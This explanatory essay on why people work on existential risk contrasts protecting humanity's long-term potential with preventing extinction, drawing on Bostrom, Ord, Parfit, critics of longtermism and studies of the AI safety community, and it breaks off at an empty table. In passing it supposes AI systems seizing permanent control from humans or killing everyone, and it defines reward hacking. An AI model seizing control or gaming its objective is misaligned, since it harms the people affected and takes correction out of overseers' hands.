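# Why people work on existential risk: the value of a vast future and the wish to prevent extinction

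## What is the difference between protecting humanity's potential and preventing extinction?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The most commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, policy specialists and donors in a small field work to reduce these risks, and they give different reasons for doing so. Some want to protect the enormous value that a long future could hold (the future-potential motive). Others want to prevent the death of everyone alive or the end of humanity, and would want this even if they expected the future to be short (the extinction-prevention motive). The extinction-prevention motive includes present-people reasons, which concern everyone alive now, including oneself and one's family.

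The wish to protect humanity's potential differs from the wish to prevent extinction, but the two are easy to confuse because either can lead a person to worry about nuclear war or a pandemic.

### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the damage is "endurable" or "terminal". A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. He defined existential risks as both global and terminal, meaning they would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. "Terminal" here includes harm that victims survive but never recover from, such as a life sentence in prison. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, calls this usage idiosyncratic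 because readers going by the dictionary would take it to mean the end of the lineage.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves of the definition and divided existential catastrophes into four classes, only one of which is extinction by definition. In human extinction, humanity dies out prematurely. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never comes near the limits of what technology could do. In flawed realization, it gets near those limits but in a way that wastes most of the value it could have had. In subsequent ruination, it gets near them with good prospects but later loses those prospects permanently.

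Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, opens *The Precipice* (2020) with what humanity could lose: hundreds of millions more years on a habitable Earth, and perhaps trillions if people ever settle other worlds. Interviewed about the book on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". He uses "potential" to mean the value of the best futures that human choices could still realistically bring about. Extinction leaves only one possible future, which has no people in it. A permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia leaves a few possible futures, all of them poor.

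Extinction risk, the risk that the human species dies out, is one kind of existential risk. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. Ord mentioned one threshold in use, the death of at least 10% of the people on Earth in a single disaster. He thought the Black Death might have reached it. The 1918 influenza, which killed a few percent, did not. Neither was an existential catastrophe, because civilisation carried on.

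Much of the discussion of these risks takes place within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Ord, one of its founders, described three groups within it, which focus on global poverty, animals, and the long-term future. The third group holds some form of longtermism. Replying to the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the philosopher William MacAskill defined longtermism, in its ordinary or weak form, as the view that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. MacAskill prefers to promote the weak form because he is more confident in it and thinks the strong form would currently recommend the same actions most of the time.

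Longtermism is a view about what matters, so it naturally fits the wish to protect humanity's potential. But a person can accept longtermism and still work on existential risk because she is afraid for her children.

### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction. For example, one government could come to rule the whole world permanently. Bostrom described such cases in 2002, in which an intolerant regime uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. The regime need not kill anyone. People could go on having children for as long as the Earth can support them, but every generation would live under the same rulers or the same kind of rulers.

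A Nazi-style Reich would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Bostrom classed one lasting a decade as an endurable risk, extremely horrible but something from which humanity could eventually recover. A permanent Reich would be a case of lock-in, an event after which some feature of the world persists for a very long time.

Someone who wants to protect humanity's potential has to rank a permanent dictatorship close to extinction. Bostrom did so in 2013, when he wrote that the classes of existential risk other than extinction are of "comparable seriousness". Someone who wants to prevent extinction would also oppose the dictatorship, for the same reasons anyone opposes tyranny. But if nobody dies early and humanity survives, the dictatorship is not the outcome she set out to prevent.

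Some extinctions would also not be existential catastrophes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity is certain to die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe; dying out early would be the catastrophe. Bostrom even calls it an existential success if humanity ends after realising most of its potential. *Homo sapiens* could also vanish by turning into something else. Ord allows that digital beings might one day replace humans, and would count them as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil its potential. People attached to human beings as they are may well see that outcome as simply extinction. The two definitions still agree about any disaster that might kill everyone this century.

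### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the comparison that best separates the motives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes, he asked readers to consider three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

A war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit believed that the second difference is very much greater than the first, though he thought most people would say the first is greater.

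With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million. The total war kills those 80 million as well, so the first step, from peace to the 99% war, causes 99 times as many deaths as the second. Parfit instead counted the future that the total war would destroy. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old; if its whole possible history were one day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. Bostrom calculated that a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years comes to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. On that count, the second step loses more than a million times as many lives as the first, nearly all of them lives that never begin.

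The main point of disagreement is whether lives that never begin can be a loss. On a person-affecting moral view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never conceived cannot be worse off. On this view, the war that kills everyone is worse than the war that kills 99% because 80 million more people die, and the empty billion years afterwards do not make it any worse. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Ord admits that as a younger man he took comfort in the idea that humanity's destruction "would not be bad at all", since merely possible people cannot suffer. He changed his mind, but the reviewer found his case for caring about the far future incomplete.

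The extinction-prevention motive does not require a person-affecting view, because some people object to the end of humanity in itself. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, wrote of a commitment to the future of humanity as "a vast project" that includes the search for knowledge, the growth of artistic and other traditions, and the hope that one's grandchildren will have grandchildren. For someone who thinks like this, the war that kills everyone ends a project that the war that kills 99% only damages, and this loss is much greater than the additional 80 million deaths. It does not depend on how many people would have lived over the next billion years.

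So there are at least three answers to how much worse the third outcome is than the second. The difference could be 80 million deaths, those deaths and the end of human history, or those deaths and the loss of nearly all the value there could ever have been.

Parfit's ranking assumes that the 80 million survivors rebuild. If they never do, the 99% war is already an existential catastrophe, of the kind Bostrom calls unrecovered collapse. The difference between the two wars then becomes much smaller for someone motivated by humanity's future potential, but stays the same for someone who counts only deaths.

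In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord gave a cleaner test case, in which everybody painlessly disappears at the end of a natural lifespan and nobody comes after them. This meets his definition of an existential catastrophe, but it cuts no life short, so concern for present people gives hardly any reason to object. He added that in almost all realistic scenarios the people alive at the time would suffer terribly, which is why the two motives seldom diverge in practice.

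Someone can care about a vast future with only present people in mind, if they hope those people will live long enough to be part of it. In 2002 Bostrom pointed out that if a desirable future has to include people now alive, most of whom would rather not die, then even a smooth arrival at an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then. He did not try to settle whether "desirable" should be understood that way.

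### Ord's five grounds for concern

Parfit's argument is one of several in *The Precipice*. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Ethics of existential risk* lists the five grounds for concern that Ord discusses: the present, the future, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. Only the present and the future fit clearly under the two motives.

The reason based on the present is that a catastrophe would be terrible for everyone alive when it struck. They would die early and, in Ord's words, "witness the downfall of everything that they've ever cared about". This reason concerns present people and belongs to the extinction-prevention motive. If the catastrophe comes in 2090, however, many of its victims are not born yet. A person-affecting view can still count them if they will exist whatever anyone does about the risk.

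The future-based reason is everything that humanity could still become, which is the same as the future-potential motive. For Ord, this includes both how many people could live and how much better their lives could be. He treats a world in which everyone lives as well as the luckiest people do today as a lower bound.

The argument from the past draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Ord said that without what earlier generations passed down, no one could make even a crude iron shovel, and that a generation that let this inheritance perish would be the first in 10,000 to fail. This seems to be a reason to prevent extinction regardless of whether humanity has a thousand years left or a billion. But Ord also suggested that because people cannot repay the dead, they discharge the debt by helping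 those who come next, which makes it a duty to future generations. People could also fail in this duty without going extinct, for example if a regime burned every library.

It is harder to say whether the argument from civilisational virtues is about protecting potential or preventing extinction. Ord treats humanity as a single agent and asks how well it behaves. A typical species lasts about a million years and humans have been around for some 200,000, so he compares humanity to an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble and willing to risk the rest of its life for the next few hours. In his account, this recklessness is shocking because so many years lie ahead, which makes the argument one about potential. But carelessness with the lives of eight billion people would be a vice even if humanity had almost no future.

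The argument from cosmic significance can support either preventing extinction or protecting humanity's potential. If Earth is the only place in the universe with intelligent life, extinction would remove the only instance of it, and a person can mind that without thinking about how long it would have lasted. Ord, as quoted in the wiki entry, emphasizes potential, saying this may be the only chance ever to "shape the universe toward what is right". A permanent dictatorship would also waste that chance, even if humanity survived.

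On the wiki entry's discussion page, an editor tried sorting the grounds differently, by whether they also support work on global catastrophes from which humanity would recover. The editor thought that the arguments from the present and from civilisational virtue do, and that those from the past and from cosmic significance probably don't. That seems right, because people die in either kind of disaster, but if humanity recovers, there are still people to inherit what past generations left.

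So a person who cites a debt to her ancestors, or humanity's place in the universe, has not yet said which of the two motives she has.

### Motive and target

You can't infer a person's motive (why she works on a risk) from her target (what she works on). Someone who studies extinction doesn't necessarily care about extinction, and someone who studies lock-in doesn't necessarily care about the far future, as the four invented workers in the table show. In the last cell, AI takeover means that AI systems permanently seize control from humans, whether or not humans survive.

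| | Target: extinction | Target: loss of potential, with or without extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Future-potential motive** | A longtermist biologist works only on pandemics that could kill everyone, because extinction would cancel the long future. | A political scientist looks for ways to stop a world dictatorship from becoming permanent, because of the generations who would have to live under it. |
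| **Extinction-prevention motive** | A doctor works on early detection of engineered viruses because she does not want her patients, her family or herself to die. | A parent fears for her children and works on preventing AI takeover, including takeovers that would leave them alive and powerless. |

The biologist and the doctor could work together for years without discovering that they disagree about Parfit's three outcomes. Alexander makes the same point about real projects. The average biosecurity project that longtermist funders supported in 2022 aimed to stop pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. One reason to value that work is that it helps humanity survive to have a flourishing future, and another is that such a pandemic might kill "you and everyone you know".

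### Motive, justification and frame

People also confuse motives, justifications and frames. A motive is what moves a person to do the work. A justification is an argument that the work is worth doing, and it can be sound even if it motivates nobody. A frame is the reason someone gives in public or when recruiting others, which may differ from their own motive.

Ord's Future of Life Institute interview covers justification, motive and framing. He offered his five grounds as justifications and said that a listener who accepts any one of them has reason to care. The reason "that moves me the most", he said, is humanity's long-term future and how important it is. On framing, he said that he had tried hard to write for general readers, and he called the reasons rooted in the present the most obvious ones, though they are not his main motive. The familiar argument that even a tiny chance of extinction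 outweighs everything else, because the future could hold 10<sup>30</sup> people, had always struck him as "a bit like a trick", and he knew that people from the humanities found it alarming.

Alexander made a similar distinction in his post. He wrote that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so, but that with everyone else he prefers to start from the danger of dying soon, because this doesn't require them to accept a controversial philosophy first. MacAskill replied that he gets nervous about promoting anything other than what people fundamentally believe or care about. They disagree about how to frame the case for work on existential risk, and neither man's choice of frame settles what motivates most people in the field.

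A moral view can imply that reducing existential risk is good without implying that it should take priority over other causes. Someone can therefore sincerely want to reduce the risk but lack a sufficient justification for putting it first. *Ethics of existential risk* gives the welfare of farmed animals as an example of a problem that may be much easier to make progress on, so someone who thinks existential risk is about as important as other major problems might sensibly work on something else.

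Few people seem to have only one of the two motives. Alexander gives both reasons for the same pandemic project, and Ord, a very clear case of the future-potential motive, also says that a catastrophe would be terrible for everyone alive. It is therefore more useful to ask how much weight each motive carries. One way to find out is to imagine removing one of the things at stake and see how much concern remains. Ord said in passing that if every trend pointed towards a dreary future with hardly any value, "I wouldn't be that concerned about existential risk", whereas the doctor in the table would be just as worried as before.

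## Was the field founded on hopes for a vast future?

By the time Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020, people had been warning for at least 65 years that new technology might end the human species. Whether the field grew out of hopes for a vast future depends partly on which of them count as its founders. The scientists who feared nuclear war in the 1950s wrote mostly about survival. Around 2000, a small circle of philosophers and technologists wrote about descendants who would spread through space and outgrow human biology. Effective altruists later adopted the circle's main argument, which critics cite when they accuse the field of neglecting living people.

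### Warnings about nuclear war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) after fallout from a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini harmed a crew of Japanese fishermen. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might kill everyone, a minority suddenly and the rest slowly. They asked readers to think of themselves as members of a species "whose disappearance none of us can desire". The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* describes this as an appeal to "species consciousness".

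The signatories doubted that the appeal would work on its own. The word "mankind", they wrote, "feels vague and abstract", and people hardly grasp that the danger is to "themselves and their children and their grandchildren". So the manifesto contains both parts of the wish to prevent extinction: attachment to humanity, and fear for oneself and one's family. Near the end, it promises "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom", but it doesn't estimate how long this progress might last or how many people might enjoy it.

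They also distinguished between disasters that humanity could recover from and the one it could not. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, they wrote, the world might recover within a few centuries. They called the loss of great cities "one of the minor disasters" of a nuclear war. Bostrom built his definition of existential risk on much the same distinction 47 years later.

This text doesn't reliably show the signatories' own motives. They promised to avoid any word that would appeal to one group more than another, so they needed reasons that both communists and anti-communists could accept. Any of the eleven could have cared more about the distant future than the manifesto suggests.

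In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies up to 2020, Beard and Torres (2024) place Russell and Einstein among the "concerned scientists" who came before the field. They say earlier warnings were about the process of dying out and the loss of life, while Bostrom's were about lost potential. This is broadly right, but their history contains exceptions. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". The astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned in 1983 that soot from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", calculated that about 500 trillion people could be born if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years.

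The journalist Jonathan Schell also gave great weight to unborn people in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He treated extinction as two losses: everyone alive would die, and no future generations would be born. So the argument from the size of the future predates the work of those now credited with it or blamed for it, and some of its early proponents mainly wanted to prevent a nuclear war.

### The transhumanists

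Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* because he considered all the threats together and asked what each would do to humanity's potential. They trace his outlook to two views. One is total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so adding happy people improves the world. Some utilitarians reject this, including the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote that they "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The other view is transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence.

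Transhumanists formed a community in the late 1980s and 1990s, largely over the internet. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" gives an idea of what they hoped for. In it, a posthuman writes to the twenty-first century and struggles to describe feelings that no human has had. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a "Singularity", a period when machine intelligence would improve so quickly that it would irreversibly transform human life. They thought this would be good and wanted to help bring it about.

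These hopes led to worries about extinction because the technologies that might fulfil them might also wipe out humanity. For example, gene editing might halt ageing, but it might also let someone build an unusually dangerous virus. A superintelligent machine might solve most human problems, or it might kill everyone because its makers gave it the wrong goal. People who badly wanted these technologies therefore had a reason to study how they could go wrong.

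The transhumanists may have been thinking of living people as well as distant generations. Many leading technologists and futurists at the time thought a Singularity or a cure for ageing had a fairly high chance of arriving within several decades. Anyone who believed this could hope to see the vast future in person, and so had a reason to protect it for their own sake and that of others then alive.

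Other people were writing about the same dangers without sharing these hopes. In a 2000 *WIRED* article, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that people stop pursuing technologies that are too dangerous. The cosmologist Martin Rees guessed in 2003 that civilisation had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres say that Rees and the philosopher John Leslie contributed to the field's foundation, but they still begin its history with Bostrom, which makes its origins look more transhumanist. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) instead begins about 75 years ago, with the people who tried to avert nuclear war and environmental breakdown, and transhumanism comes later in that history.

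### The argument from astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) made the clearest argument from the size of the future in *Astronomical Waste*. He began with the energy that stars are giving off and no one is using. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people, so with every moment before humanity settles space, some lives that could have existed are lost.

To estimate the number, he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. For the larger of his two estimates, he also assumed that computers can run human minds, that the computers built around one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>. For the smaller, he assumed only biological humans, with 10 billion of them living around an average star.

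| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| People each star could support at one time | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| People in the whole supercluster at one time | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Potential lives lost for each second of delay | about 10<sup>29</sup> | more than 10<sup>13</sup> |

The last row is based on a life of about a century, or roughly three billion seconds. Even the smaller figure comes to more than ten trillion lives per second. Bostrom said that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

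Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of speeding up technology, even though reaching the stars one second earlier would create more lives than any charity could save. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might speed up or delay settlement by years or decades. A delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the possible future lives, but an existential catastrophe would lose all of them.

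Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in settling the stars in exchange for cutting existential risk by one percentage point. If the stars stay usable for one billion years, raising the chance of reaching them by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years of settlement. His figure is higher because galaxies last longer than a billion years. He concluded that "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

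The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, and that a life doesn't count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thought that slightly weaker assumptions would give the same result, and that people who value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness should also accept it. But someone with a person-affecting view has no reason to do the calculation.

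Bostrom considered such a person in the last part of the paper. If she expects nobody then alive to reach the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people living at the time, or 240 billion years in total. He judged this a very large disaster, comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that should override every other concern. If she gives even a 1% chance to those people surviving long enough to benefit from settling space, the stakes may again become astronomical. She would then also want technology to arrive quickly, before they died of old age. So the paper most often cited for the future-potential case also contains an early version of a case based on people already alive.

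Effective altruists kept the part of Bostrom's argument about safety and mostly dropped the part about delay. According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use that phrase to support longtermism usually mean the value lost by never settling space, or by settling it badly, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost by settling it late.

### From transhumanism to effective altruism

Beard and Torres sort the research since 2002 into three waves, which differ in their definitions, values, classifications and methods. The first wave is Bostrom and the transhumanists, and the second is effective altruists. The second wave grew after Ord helped found Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. These donors mostly gave to fight poverty and tropical disease. Some of them then reasoned that they should try to protect the future, because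 they wanted to help as many people as possible and most people who will ever live have not been born.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Peter Singer, writing with Matt Wage, made this argument directly. They acknowledged that billions of people would probably die painfully in an extinction, but wrote that "The worst thing about human extinction is that there would be no future generations". Bostrom himself made the case to effective altruists in a talk at that year's San Francisco conference of EA Global (2015), posted as *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes*.

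Effective altruists did not have to accept transhumanism, though, because their argument applies to whatever a person values, such as happiness, art or science, and works even if future people look just like people today. They also brought money, and Beard and Torres credit the movement with supporting existing institutes and helping to start new ones, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Beard and Torres estimate that a large portion of scholars in the field, "maybe a significant majority", are effective altruists with longtermist convictions. This estimate is their impression as insiders rather than a count, and it leaves out the engineers, officials and donors who also work on these risks.

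The third wave includes disaster researchers, environmental scientists and policy specialists who are less interested in maximising future value. One of them, the lawyer and researcher Karin Kuhlemann, holds that extinction would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings" as they die. On this view, a catastrophe that kills half of humanity is much closer in badness to one that kills everybody than Parfit thought. Kuhlemann therefore wants the field to study slow problems such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity, which could do enormous damage without causing extinction, as well as sudden ones like asteroid impacts and runaway AI. So the wish to prevent extinction for the sake of people already alive was established in the academic field before 2020.

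Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not separate social groups and that many scholars have moved between them without feeling that they had changed their minds. Torres also took part in this history, as a leading critic of longtermism and as a researcher whose work appears in the third wave. That involvement may have influenced the account, which presents transhumanism as the field's starting point and the critics as its latest stage.

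### The case against the field

The critics start from the ranking that Beckstead, Singer and Wage endorsed. If losing the future is by far the worst thing about extinction, then any disaster that leaves the future intact is minor by comparison, however many people it kills. Bostrom drew this conclusion in 2002, when he called wars, epidemics and famines "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because they had not changed humanity's long-term fate. Beard and Torres took the title of their history from this phrase.

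In two 2021 essays, for *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*, Torres argued that longtermism goes far beyond ordinary concern for future generations. On Torres's reading, longtermists value an abstract "potential" so highly that it could justify neglecting people who are suffering now. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, made a related case the same year in *Democratising Risk*. They called the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach" and objected that its moral outlook does not represent humanity at large. They also thought the framework needlessly ties the study of extinction to longtermist ethics. Researchers can investigate how a virus might kill everyone without first deciding how many people ought to live in the future.

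The philosopher Alice Crary gives the most thorough version of the argument in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She says that longtermists let the number of possible future people drown out moral problems that exist today. Her main example is climate change. In their books, Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and they conclude that AI and engineered pathogens are more urgent. Crary finds this callous because climate change is already killing and displacing people, and it falls hardest on racialised and Indigenous groups that have long suffered injustice.

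She attributes longtermism's success to its compatibility with the interests of wealthy donors rather than the quality of its arguments. Longtermists, she writes, favour clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements, none of which requires much change to existing economic arrangements. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main affiliation. On this view, a movement that depends on technology fortunes is unlikely to examine how those fortunes were made.

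Crary calls the people whom longtermists recruit "earnest individuals", and she criticises what their work leads them to overlook, not their sincerity. She would still object if they stopped caring about the far future. Singer later proposed something like this, with effective altruists concentrating again on poverty and education, and Crary rejects his proposal because she thinks effective altruism itself cannot recognise structural injustice. Much of her criticism would therefore apply equally to someone who works on pandemics only to keep their neighbours from dying.

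### The replies

Defenders of longtermism have accused Torres of quoting selectively. In the clearest example, Torres quoted Bostrom's claim in "Astronomical Waste" that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but left out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". The full sentence describes what follows from utilitarianism, a theory Bostrom's defenders say he does not hold.

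The defenders are right about this quotation, and the omission matters a lot to anyone trying to understand what Bostrom himself cares about. But they can't dismiss the argument as an exercise in utilitarian theory, because Bostrom wrote in the same paper that utilitarians "are not the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste", and he gave people with several other moral views reasons to agree.

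Torres also quoted a later essay in which Bostrom called a disaster that humanity survives "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres omitted, Bostrom wrote that perhaps people should regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Here too the full text is less callous than the quotation, though it still contains the ranking that Torres objects to.

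A third dispute concerns Beckstead's doctoral thesis, in which he wrote that saving a life in a rich country could be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate more and so have larger effects on the future. Crary counts this as evidence of a racist strain in longtermist thinking. Beckstead's defenders reply that he added "all else being equal", and that all else isn't equal because a donation goes much further in a poor country. They also mention that he was giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while writing the thesis on a graduate student's income of about $20,000 a year.

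Beckstead's donations are useful evidence about motives, though they don't strengthen his argument. Someone who had read only the thesis might have wrongly concluded that he cared little about poor people alive today.

The defenders say longtermists care about climate change but give it less money because philanthropists already spend billions of dollars on it, while few people work on engineered pandemics. This answers the charge of indifference but not Crary's complaint about priorities, since longtermists still rank climate change below AI and pathogens.

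People who don't hope for a technological utopia can share this ranking. Russell and Einstein, who made no estimate of the future's size, also called the destruction of great cities a minor disaster next to the end of the human race. They did not have to choose which to prevent, because abolishing war would have prevented both. Crary's objection applies to donors who did have to choose, such as one who moved money from famine relief to AI research in 2023.

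### Do newcomers inherit the founders' motives?

Even if the critics are right about Bostrom, Ord and Beckstead, they have only described what a few authors argued. Thousands of people have entered the field since, and anyone who claims that they share the founders' motives would have to show how they came to share them. The best attempt so far to trace this concerns AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm.

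In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety form and maintain a community. They looked at how members exchange ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what to believe. They also concluded that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk are foundational to this community. Members take these ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

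The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors were critical of the AI industry. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the editors argued that the power and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. The editors' stance doesn't discredit Ahmed and colleagues' findings, but the researchers were studying a community's influence and didn't poll its members about their reasons.

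Their materials are also better evidence of which justifications the community accepts than of what motivates individuals, because people who post on a forum, enter a prize competition or publish a paper are usually trying to persuade someone. A researcher who is mostly afraid for her children might still write about future generations in a grant application. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, announced a companion study of people working on AI alignment, but its subject was how they do their work.

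Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student who illustrates the difficulty. She studies computer science and is interested in the ethical consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and eventually takes a job building language models, while reading safety research in her spare time. The founders' ideas clearly influence her choice of career. But she cared about the consequences of technology before she read their work, and Ahmed and colleagues don't say whether she ever came to care about the distant future.

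*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a description of the field's practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". This could mean events in the distant future or events with long-lasting effects. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years might accept the description in the second sense, even if the loss of future generations played no part in her decision to work in the field.

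A more recent account, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), still traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and notes the heavy influence of effective altruism. It also describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, turned the philosophers' concerns into five technical problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Engineers can work on this problem without having any opinion about the value of a vast future.

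Fear of intelligent machines did not begin with the transhumanists, either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. A newcomer who hasn't heard of "Astronomical Waste" can have the same fear.

Still, the community could pass on its founders' views more effectively than an ordinary academic field could. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, warns that a group this close-knit may come to think alike because it relies so much on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their methods and let outsiders check them. That would help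 with mistaken claims about AI, but it would not reveal why researchers made those claims.

People who find the argument about future lives absurd may also leave the field or never apply, so those who stay would agree with the founders more than newcomers do. Others may disagree but keep quiet. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers may have held back criticism of effective altruism for fear of losing funding. If so, fewer people in the field accept the founding arguments than public agreement suggests.

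## Is concern for people alive today enough to justify the work?

If a pandemic or an AI system might kill everyone within a researcher's lifetime, concern for people alive today could give her good reason to work on preventing it, even if she rejects the founders' argument about future lives. Several effective altruists have argued this since 2022, and others have tried to check it with arithmetic.

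The answer depends on who is deciding. Concern for people alive today justifies much more government spending on these risks. It may also be enough for a donor comparing charities, but that depends on a number nobody knows how to measure. A person's wish to survive is almost never enough on its own to justify a career in this work.

### The argument from living people

Alexander's argument in “Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk” is mainly about timing. He cited a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such an AI had goals that conflicted with human survival, it could kill most people now under 50, along with everyone they know. Alexander also thought longtermists and people who plan carefully for the next hundred years would rarely disagree in practice, though MacAskill replied that any such agreement is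 fragile.

Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, had made a similar case two months earlier in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). He is sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and cares significantly more about people alive now than about distant generations. He wrote that these disagreements with other effective altruists have "basically no important implications for my actions". He argued that most of the movement's conclusions are sufficiently supported if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He added that people already accept that small chances of disaster are worth a lot of effort to remove, since they expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand.

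*Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism*. It argues that debates about longtermism are mostly unnecessary because AI doesn't have to be very dangerous to be the most likely cause of your own death and your family's. But the post also describes a newcomer who might wonder why she shouldn't work for an ordinary charity instead, given a moderate chance of a disaster, a small chance that she can help, and a tiny effect if she does.

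Eli Lifland had raised this doubt in 2022 in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, objecting that Nanda gave thresholds for how large the risks are but did not calculate how far anyone can reduce them. A 1% risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). But if nobody can lower that risk, its size is no reason to work on it instead of on malaria.

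### The cost of saving one life

To compare work on existential risk with other charities, one can calculate what it costs to save the life of one person who is alive today:

cost per present life saved = spending ÷ (reduction in risk × people alive)

The reduction in risk is the fall in the probability that everyone dies. If a project lowers that probability from 10% to 9%, the reduction is one percentage point, or 0.01.

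People usually compare work on existential risk with malaria prevention. Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955* estimates that money directed in 2022–2024 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and Malaria Consortium, which provides preventive medicine, saved a life for $5,000 on average. In May 2026 GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that the $1 billion or more it had directed to malaria prevention would save more than 235,000 lives, at roughly $4,300 each.

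With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Saving that many people through malaria prevention, at $5,000 per life, would cost $400 billion. If safety work can lower the risk by a point for less than that, it saves people alive today at a lower cost per life.

Three participants in the debate have put numbers into the formula, with very different results.

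| | Alexander | A commenter | Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|
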